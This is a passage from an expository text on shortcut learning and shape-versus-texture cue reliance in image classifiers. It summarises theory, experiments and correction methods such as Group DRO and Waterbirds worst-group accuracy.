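Lim and colleagues also show that shortcut features can dominate even when a penalty stops the margins from growing. This means shortcuts don't win only because training seeks large margins, the explanation that earlier work favoured and that the two-feature example illustrates. In experiments with ResNet-18 on realistic datasets, the shortcuts were less predictive than the true labels but more available.

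### A shortcut that holds back the core cue

A shortcut can also slow down the learning of the core cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for an artificial task. Each input is a list of *d* entries, all either +1 or −1, and the label is

*y* = −*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>.

The label *y* is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone carries any information about the label, so no weighted sum of the entries can solve the task. The third entry, the shortcut, equals *y* in most examples and −*y* in the exceptions, which make up a share *λ* of the examples (this *λ* is unrelated to the one in the previous table). The remaining entries are random noise.

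The network has a single hidden layer of *p* units and computes

*f*(*x*) = (1/*p*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> max(0, *w*<sub>j</sub> · *x*).

Training adjusts both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a fresh batch of random examples at each step, and uses the logistic loss. The theorem assumes small starting weights, a wide enough hidden layer and large batches. It also assumes that *λ* is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so exceptions become ever rarer as the inputs get longer. Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*<sup>−C</sup> for some constant *C*, after at most about log(*d*)/*η* steps,

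accuracy on ordinary examples ≥ 1 − *d*<sup>−C</sup> and accuracy on exceptions ≤ *d*<sup>−C</sup>.

For long inputs, the network classifies almost every ordinary example correctly but misclassifies almost every exception. Without the shortcut, this kind of network would have learned XOR in about the same number of steps.

The proof divides training into two main phases. In the first, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR signal both grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about √*d*, so it soon determines nearly every answer. In the second phase, the shortcut gives the ordinary examples large margins. An example with margin *m* contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*m*</sup>), so these examples almost stop contributing, and the XOR weights lose most of the gradient that was making them grow. The exceptions still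 have large losses, but they are too rare to make up for it.

The theorem covers a training run of a certain length, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later. There is no full proof yet for a constant share of exceptions, but simulations with 100 entries suggest that the outcome depends on that share. With enough exceptions, the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, and several hidden units picked up the XOR signal at around step 500. The network could eventually classify both groups perfectly, though it kept the shortcut in a separate set of units.

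LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for an idealised network with one unit. Once the shortcut has reached its plateau, the XOR weight catches up after a time

*τ* = ln(√*γ*/*w*<sub>0</sub>) / (2*λ*(1 − *λ*)*γ*), where *γ* = ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

and *w*<sub>0</sub> is the size of the XOR weight at the start of that period. Dividing *τ* by the step size gives the number of steps. With *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 and the step size of 0.05 from their simulations, catching up takes about 370 steps if 5% of the examples are exceptions, 1,180 if 1% are, and 8,070 if 0.1% are. A training run of 1,000 steps would thus end with XOR ahead in the first case and the shortcut ahead in the other two.

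### Is the core cue lost or unused?

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the core cue, or it may have learned the cue and given it too little weight. The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers supply. If those features include the core cue, retraining the last layer on images where the shortcut does not help should be enough to reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting does this by retraining only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. This method needs the kind of separate units seen in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations.

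Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, with hair colour as the CelebA task and gender as the shortcut. They also used the small photographs of CIFAR-10, adding a faint digit in the corner that matched the class. For each dataset they made a clean version, in which the shortcut was uninformative, and a skewed one. They trained hybrid networks in which some layers learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones.

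A ResNet-18 trained on clean Waterbirds images misclassified 2.1% of a clean test set. When trained on a version with 127 of every 128 images skewed, it misclassified 18.2%. Training the last layer on clean images and all the other layers on skewed ones removed about 67% of the additional errors, bringing the error rate down to roughly 7.4%. Across all three datasets and four network designs, under the same skew, a clean last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the additional errors.

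Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that deep layers are mostly responsible for "forgetting" core features. "Forgetting" is a little misleading for the last layer, which only weights the features it receives from earlier layers. Most of the damage there is a failure to use the core cue, and only the remaining 12% to 33% suggests that earlier layers had lost information about it. These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet before they were trained on data with the shortcut, so they probably began with useful features for birds and faces. A network that starts from random weights may have fewer such features to recover.

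The reverse hybrids, with clean early layers and skewed later ones, show where a network encodes the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov report that this happens mainly in shallow layers, but the depth varied with the cue. In a vision transformer they divided into six blocks, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit took place in the second and third blocks. For gender in CelebA, 59% to 65% of the encoding took place in the fifth block, just before the last layer, in all four designs. Gender may take more layers to encode because it combines many features of a photograph, whereas a digit is a simple local mark. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any case, so a correction aimed at one layer may work for one dataset and fail for another.

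### Which camera took the picture

A network can also encode a cue without relying on it much. Earlier research found that an encoder, the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of features, retains traces of the camera that took a picture and of how software processed it. Stojnić and colleagues measured separately whether this information is present and whether it interferes with recognition. They tested for presence by training a linear classifier to predict the camera model or exposure time from the encoder's features. To test for interference, they used photographs of the same subjects from smartphones and digital cameras. They checked whether it became harder to match a smartphone picture to a digital camera picture of the same subject when the wrong candidates also came from smartphones.

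They attribute the traces to correlations between cameras and subjects. In about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. To test this explanation, they selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which the association between camera settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ResNet-50 trained on the set with the strongest association showed the most interference and was the worst at recognising what the pictures showed. Tests for whether the traces were merely present gave less consistent results.

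In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, traces of compression were easy to detect after two of the network's five blocks and harder to detect in the deepest ones. In a network trained on pictures where the researchers had tied compression strongly to the class, the traces became easier to detect all the way through. Because a network can extract a cue and then largely drop it, as the first one did, finding a cue in an early layer is weak evidence that a model's answers depend on it.

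When Stojnić and colleagues randomly altered the colours of training images, blurred them and turned some grey, the network became much less sensitive to both camera and processing. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. They added one linear layer to encoders that others had already trained, and trained it to hide the compression settings. This hid other traces too, including those of the camera, without harming recognition. The traces also have a use, since the networks most sensitive to them were better at telling generated images from real ones.

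### Corrections and what they need

Some corrections use the order in which networks learn cues. Just Train Twice first trains a network briefly, then treats the images the network gets wrong as likely exceptions and gives them more weight in a second round of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests that the first round needs to last until the shortcut dominates, because before then the network's errors will not identify the exceptions. A simpler correction is to discard some of the ordinary images, which raises the share of exceptions and, by the same analysis, slows the learning of the shortcut.

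The reproducibility study compared five corrections under difficult conditions. Most of its datasets had 800 training images and 200 for choosing settings. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in each class followed the shortcut. All the corrections started from the same biased networks:

- Last-layer retraining used Deep Feature Reweighting as described above.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations of class and shortcut with the largest losses.
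- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer, asks a teacher whether the class has really changed, and adds the images where it has not to the training set.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The first four rows are the symmetric versions.

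| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
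| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, but unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, a second network trained on balanced images that stood in for a human expert. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, helped develop CFKD. On an asymmetric version of the cancer task, CFKD brought no improvement, and last-layer retraining did best.

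Last-layer retraining did much worse here than Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest. Except on the follicles, it had only eight images per combination, and they came from the training set, although the method's developers recommend images the network has not seen. The network that judged the brightness of squares had already memorised its training images, so the last layer had almost nothing to correct. The follicle dataset had 93 images per combination, and the network still made errors on many of them, so retraining raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%. The poor result on the squares therefore does not show that the network had failed to learn the core cue.

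Every method except CFKD also needs someone to label which images contain the shortcut. The study tested whether this could be automated with SpRAy, which computes a heatmap of the pixels behind each answer and groups similar heatmaps together. The groups were not good enough to use on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the hair-colour task, where the shortcut was gender. Even with correct labels, most datasets had only two images of each rare combination for choosing settings, so a single image could change which version of a correction looked best.

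## Cue preference and cue reliance: conflict tests and suppression tests

A cue-conflict test measures a network's cue preference by showing it images in which two cues point to different classes and counting which cue its answers follow. A suppression test measures cue reliance by removing or weakening one cue in ordinary images and recording how far accuracy falls.

A network can prefer one cue and rely more on another. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if its texture matches the image and 2 more if its shape matches. Cats and foxes have similar fur, so a cat's fur earns both classes 3 points.

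| Image | Cat | Fox | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without its texture | 2 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without its shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat or fox, at random |
| Cat's shape, elephant's texture | 2 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |

When texture and shape conflict, this network classifies by texture. Yet removing texture doesn't lower its accuracy, while removing shape lowers it to chance. Much of the long argument over whether convolutional networks use texture or shape comes from confusing cue preference, which conflict tests measure, with cue reliance, which suppression tests measure.

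### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) built the best-known cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and elephant, and collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. They defined a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same throughout. For an animal this was usually a close-up of skin or fur, and for bottles it was a picture full of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

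They also tried simply taking texture away. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of edges. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers wanted images that looked more like photographs and still set the cues against each other, and they made them by style transfer:

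1. A trained network processes the object picture, and the algorithm records the responses of its inner layers, which depend on what is where. This is the "content".
2. The same network processes the texture picture, and the algorithm records how strongly each pair of features responds together over the whole image. For features *i* and *j* this is *G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *F*<sub>ik</sub>*F*<sub>jk</sub>, where *F*<sub>ik</sub> is the response of feature *i* at position *k*. The sum discards position. This is the "style".
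3. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content resembles that of the first picture and its style that of the second.

An image might show a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. When they computed the bias, they left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

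Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = *n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>)

The share of shape answers was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still gave a substantial share of shape answers.

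### Training on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a ResNet-50 could learn to prefer shape over texture. They gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that its texture no longer indicated its class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet.

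Tests on BagNets suggest that the repainting did remove local cues. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that process an image only through small windows and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylised pictures when the researchers trained and tested it on those. The full ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 92.9% to 79.0%.

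The network trained on stylised pictures also transferred well, scoring 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas the ordinary network scored only 16.4% on stylised ones. The stylised-picture network also performed better on most of the distortions the researchers tried, though not on blur. They attributed this to its shape-based representation, but results in their appendix cast some doubt on that explanation. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, where a lower error score is better, the ordinary network scored 76.7, the one trained only on stylised pictures 77.3, and one trained on both sets 69.3. The added variety may have helped more than the preference for shape did.

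### What data augmentation changes

Training on stylised images showed that the preference could change without changing the architecture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) examines what produces this preference in ordinary training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first trained networks on ambiguous images, with either the shape or the texture as the label. One set consisted of large letters built from small copies of another letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the convolutional design does not stop them from learning shape.

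Data augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random, had the largest effect. Standard training crops each picture to a random region that may cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop often cuts through the outline of the object but leaves plenty of its surface. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Starting again from random crops, the researchers then added one alteration after another:

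| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
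| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Architecture mattered less. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. Training ResNet-50 without labels gave shape biases between 14.4% and 37.0%, depending on the objective. But the method that reached 37.0% used its own data augmentation, and training with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4%.

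The networks that classified by texture still encoded shape. A linear classifier using ResNet-50's activations just before the final pooling step could identify a conflict image's shape category 66.2% of the time and its texture category 80.9% of the time (chance is 6.25%). In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to recover than texture. Much of the problem lies in how the final layers weight the features from earlier layers, as with the clean last layers in Tsoy and Konstantinov's hybrid networks.

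The table also reveals something that the ratio hides. With standard training, 40% of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a forced choice between two cues reveals little about which cues a network needs in ordinary pictures. The test leaves out colour, and conflict images are hard to make for medical scans or satellite pictures. They also raise three objections to the original experiment's method.

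Their first objection is that the texture cue is impure, because style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of contour. This is hard to dispute when the "texture" is made of whole bottles. Geirhos and colleagues had said that a texture in their sense may contain small shapes, so the disagreement is partly about what "texture" means.

The second objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks gather evidence from every position, so more of the image provides evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The 2018 experiments included a control in which silhouettes of one object were filled with the texture of another and shown on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker in this control, as expected if the objection is right, while people still preferred shape.

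The third concerns the response screen, whose icons were silhouettes and may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. Telling people to choose the texture does not rule this out, because they responded on the same kind of screen.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested the images more directly by asking 22 people to name the shape and texture categories in each. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they cannot identify some of the textures.

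Kim and colleagues also object to the score because a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Restricting the permitted answers also changes the score. When convolutional networks could use their full list of labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When only a few categories counted, the same networks averaged 20% and 30% on the same images. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

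### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with six transformations, two for each kind of cue:

- Patch shuffle cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. They used a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape, the overall layout of the object, and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, the form of its parts.
- Patch rotation leaves each square where it is but turns it, which breaks the contours that cross its border.
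- A bilateral filter smooths fine variation and spares strong edges, so it removes texture and keeps most of the outline.
- Gaussian blur smooths everything.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour.
- Channel shuffle exchanges the red, green and blue grids, which scrambles colour but keeps it.

The comparison with people used 800 ImageNet pictures, 50 in each of 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture, either the original or one with global shape, local shape, texture or colour suppressed. Timing followed the 2018 experiment, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of names and could answer "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half.

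The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model kept. The basic ResNet-50 was trained with only random crops and mirror images as augmentation, while the modern recipe adds much longer training and many more augmentations. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour | Accuracy on originals |
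|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 | 92.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50s support the last point because they share an architecture. But EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe and kept only 24%, so the effect of training should not be overstated.

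### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Suppression works on any kind of image, so Burgert and colleagues could compare fields. They trained or adapted ResNet-50s for five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite pictures. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images as 1:

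relative accuracy = (*A*<sub>suppressed</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*A*<sub>original</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>)

With ten classes, a network that falls from 80% to 45% gets (45 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.5.

On photographs, shuffling patches hurt performance by far the most. With two cues suppressed at once, networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. Medical networks depended more on colour, which often has diagnostic meaning in stained tissue or skin, but results varied by dataset. Removing texture hurt performance on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin lesions, and chest X-rays have no colour to remove. Remote sensing networks relied on texture the most of the three groups, and their performance also dropped considerably without colour. This is unsurprising, because a field or a housing estate has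 no outline comparable to a cat's.

Pretraining also had some influence, though the broad pattern remained. Remote-sensing networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 7% more performance than networks trained from scratch when shape was suppressed, and up to 20% less when texture or colour was suppressed. Texture can be a core cue for farmland but a questionable one for cats, so reliance on texture is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

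### Do the transformations isolate the cues?

To check their transformations, Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one preserved. They computed two texture scores, from local variation in brightness and the energy in fine detail, and two shape scores, by comparing edges and brightness gradients with those of the original image. On a scale where the unaltered image scores 1, the bilateral filter scored 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape, while the 6 by 6 patch shuffle scored 1.00 for texture and 0.18 for shape.

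By these measures, the experiment removed about half of the texture and more than four fifths of the shape, then compared the losses in accuracy. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore still lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The perfect score for texture also doesn't show that shuffling left the texture unchanged. Shuffling creates sharp new edges along the grid, but the formula caps the score at 1, so the extra fine detail cannot raise it.

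Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the new edges separately by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. The lines therefore account for roughly half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 and 0.35, so rearranging the patches caused most of its loss. The modern training recipe includes pasting rectangles from one picture into another and erasing rectangles. A network trained with such edges may handle shuffled patches better without depending any less on local shape, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap.

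Shuffling can also disrupt texture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares of a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels across. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows uses no long-range structure, yet it placed the right class among its top five for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures. Only about 2% of such windows fit entirely inside one square, and after shuffling nearly all the others straddle an edge created by the shuffle. A network that only added up local evidence could therefore also fail the test for "local shape". An eye or a patch of feathers that fills one of these windows is local shape in Burgert and colleagues' terms but could pass for texture in the terms used in 2018, so the two groups may in part be describing the same behaviour.

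### Images that suited the network

Another doubt is that Burgert and colleagues mostly used the ImageNet pictures about which a ResNet-50 was most confident, which seems to have favoured that kind of network. On the whole of ImageNet, the basic ResNet-50 is right 74.2% of the time and the modern one 80.4%, but on the selected originals the basic network scores 95.4% and the modern one 93.1%. The strict threshold of one half does not explain this reversal, because the basic network stayed ahead when the researchers took the highest-scoring category as the answer.

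Pictures that a network classifies with great confidence probably contain several strong cues, so removing one should reduce accuracy less than usual. A further analysis by Burgert and colleagues fits this. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without the selection by confidence, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture thus reduced accuracy by 38%, nearly double the 20% in the main experiment. Telling apart 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, is also harder than telling apart 16, so the selection may not explain the whole difference. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, so the choice of pictures partly explains why texture seemed to matter so little, but it does not change the ranking of the two cues.

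### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the two kinds of suppression comparable. The paper notes that shifting an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape scores but leaves the object just as recognisable. Such scores show that a transformation changed something, but they don't measure how much useful information it removed.

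Their alternative describes each picture by simple handcrafted measurements of its patterns at several scales and finds the combinations that best separate the 16 categories. Separability, *J*, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − *J*<sub>suppressed</sub> / *J*<sub>clean</sub>

so if *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. They applied many strengths of blur, to suppress texture, and of grid distortion, which bends the picture like a rubber sheet, to suppress shape. Then they compared accuracy where the index was similar. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more from blur than from distortion, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

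The matching may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the patch shuffle with a gentler operation and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. At one fixed setting of each, before any matching, the convolutional networks already kept 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Blur also removes shape. Burgert and colleagues measured shape at 0.66 after blur, compared with 0.80 after the bilateral filter. In addition, Jiang and colleagues fitted their measure of separability to the same 800 clean pictures, using up to 512 dimensions, so some of the separation it finds may be accidental. A transformation could destroy that part without removing anything a network needs. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and pictures they used.

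The evidence thus supports a weaker claim than the one in the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper. An older ResNet-50 needs the arrangement of nearby parts and does not only recognise surfaces. Whether it needs that arrangement more than it needs texture depends on the operations used to remove them. These results do not refute the finding that such networks followed texture when the cues conflicted. Jiang and colleagues say that the two kinds of test do not inherently contradict each other, and the network that confused cats and foxes shows how both results can be true.

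### A test without conflict

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged pieces from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

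For each picture, the score for a cue is 1 divided by the rank of that cue's correct label in the network's full ranking, so second place scores ½ and hundredth place 1/100. The network's sensitivity to the cue is its average score over all pictures. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

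This is better described as a measurement of how well each cue works alone, since no picture contains two cues that disagree, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a better measurement of preference. The invented network at the start of this section would recognise an elephant from its skin and a cat from its outline, but would still answer "elephant" when a picture combined elephant skin with a cat's outline. The separate sensitivities are more useful than a ratio. They showed, for instance, that training on mixed and partly masked pictures made networks better at using both cues, which a ratio cannot show.

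### Is the preference built into convolution?

*CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper, defends the older view in its strongest form. It argues that texture bias comes from the architecture, because small filters favour local patterns and pooling discards the spatial relations that make up a shape. If so, more data would not remove the bias. Kayyam trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of either a striped square or a dotted circle, so that shape and texture each identified the class perfectly. When the test images swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the suppression test agreed.

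The experiment is weak evidence that convolution is to blame, because a fully connected network, which has no small filters, and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone. In the texture-only test, the pattern filled the entire image, which gave texture the same advantage in area that Kayyam criticises in the 2018 images. The result is consistent with a general preference for whichever cue is easier to extract, and with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks learn shape readily when only shape predicts the label. The same work, *Position*, argues more persuasively in its abstract that researchers often mistake sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. Burgert and colleagues' results allow for that confusion, because the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the images' global layout was broken up.

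### Newer models

Models trained with language tend to depend less on texture. In Burgert and colleagues' table, CLIP came closest to people. On Kim and colleagues' pictures, three OpenCLIP models and three DINOv2 models all preferred shape. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels. The OpenCLIP models had shown no clear preference for shape on the 2018 images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict images, while networks also trained with language shifted markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do, but that preferences within a model differ greatly from one object to another.

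Vision-language models allow a different kind of conflict, between what a picture shows and what a text says. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests in which the two disagreed slightly about the same quantity. This conflict test has a standard for the right answer. If the errors from each cue are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weight for the image is

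*w*<sub>image</sub> = (1/σ²<sub>image</sub>) / (1/σ²<sub>image</sub> + 1/σ²<sub>text</sub>)

where σ is the typical size of the model's error when it has only that cue. If its errors from the image are twice as large as its errors from the text, the image should get a weight of 0.2.

The researchers checked how closely the actual weights followed the ideal ones as the cues became more or less reliable, with a slope of 1 indicating a perfect match. Two models from the Qwen family reached 0.99, and Phi-4-multimodal only 0.23. Average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler in the picture fell furthest below their ideal. When the image conflicted instead with an expectation learned from language, such as an object's usual colour, the models mostly followed the image. They reported the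 unusual colour shown in 64% to 79% of clear pictures.

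## Counterfactual images: changing what should not matter and what should

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one thing altered, which lets researchers compare a model's answers before and after. Such pairs test two requirements. When the alteration is irrelevant to the task, the answer should stay the same. When it affects what the question is about, the answer should change to the new correct one. Let *x*<sub>irr</sub> be a copy of *x* with an irrelevant change, and *x*<sub>rel</sub> a copy with a relevant change and the new correct answer *y*′. A good model *f* then satisfies

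*f*(*x*<sub>irr</sub>) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*<sub>rel</sub>) = *y*′.

A model can handle changes that should not matter but fail on changes that should, or vice versa. A classifier that labels every picture "cow" never changes its answer when the background changes, but it still answers "cow" when a camel replaces the cow. A classifier that answers "cow" only for cow-shaped animals on grass correctly stops answering "cow" when the camel appears, but it also stops when the background changes from grass to a beach.

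### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to test the first requirement. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: an ocean or a lake for water, a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Because 95% of the training birds have the matching background, the four groups are very unequal. Their approximate sizes follow from the total of 4,795 images and the 56 in the smallest group:

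| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

In the test images, half of each type of bird is on land and half on water, so even the rare combinations contain enough pictures for a stable measurement. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies:

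worst-group accuracy = min<sub>g</sub> P(*f*(*x*) = *y* | group *g*)

A ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training images, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those images. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land would therefore lose only 1.2 points on the average.

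Longer training greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. After one pass through the training images, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Worst-group accuracy reached 60.0% only after 300 passes, when the network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. This fits the earlier account of training, in which a network learns the shortcut first and then partly memorises the exceptions. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest group in that task was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

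Worst-group accuracy compares different birds on different backgrounds, so it can miss some effects of the background. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 waterbirds on water, and again classifies 80 correctly when we paste the same birds onto land. If it misclassifies a different 20 birds each time, the background has changed its prediction for 40 of them. We can detect this only by comparing the model's predictions for each bird on the two backgrounds.

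A model's accuracy on a group also depends on which birds the group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test in which the mix of species within the rare group changed between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods tested, even though they were designed to improve it. The paper also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some errors on the original version may come from mislabelled birds.

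### X-rays from different hospitals

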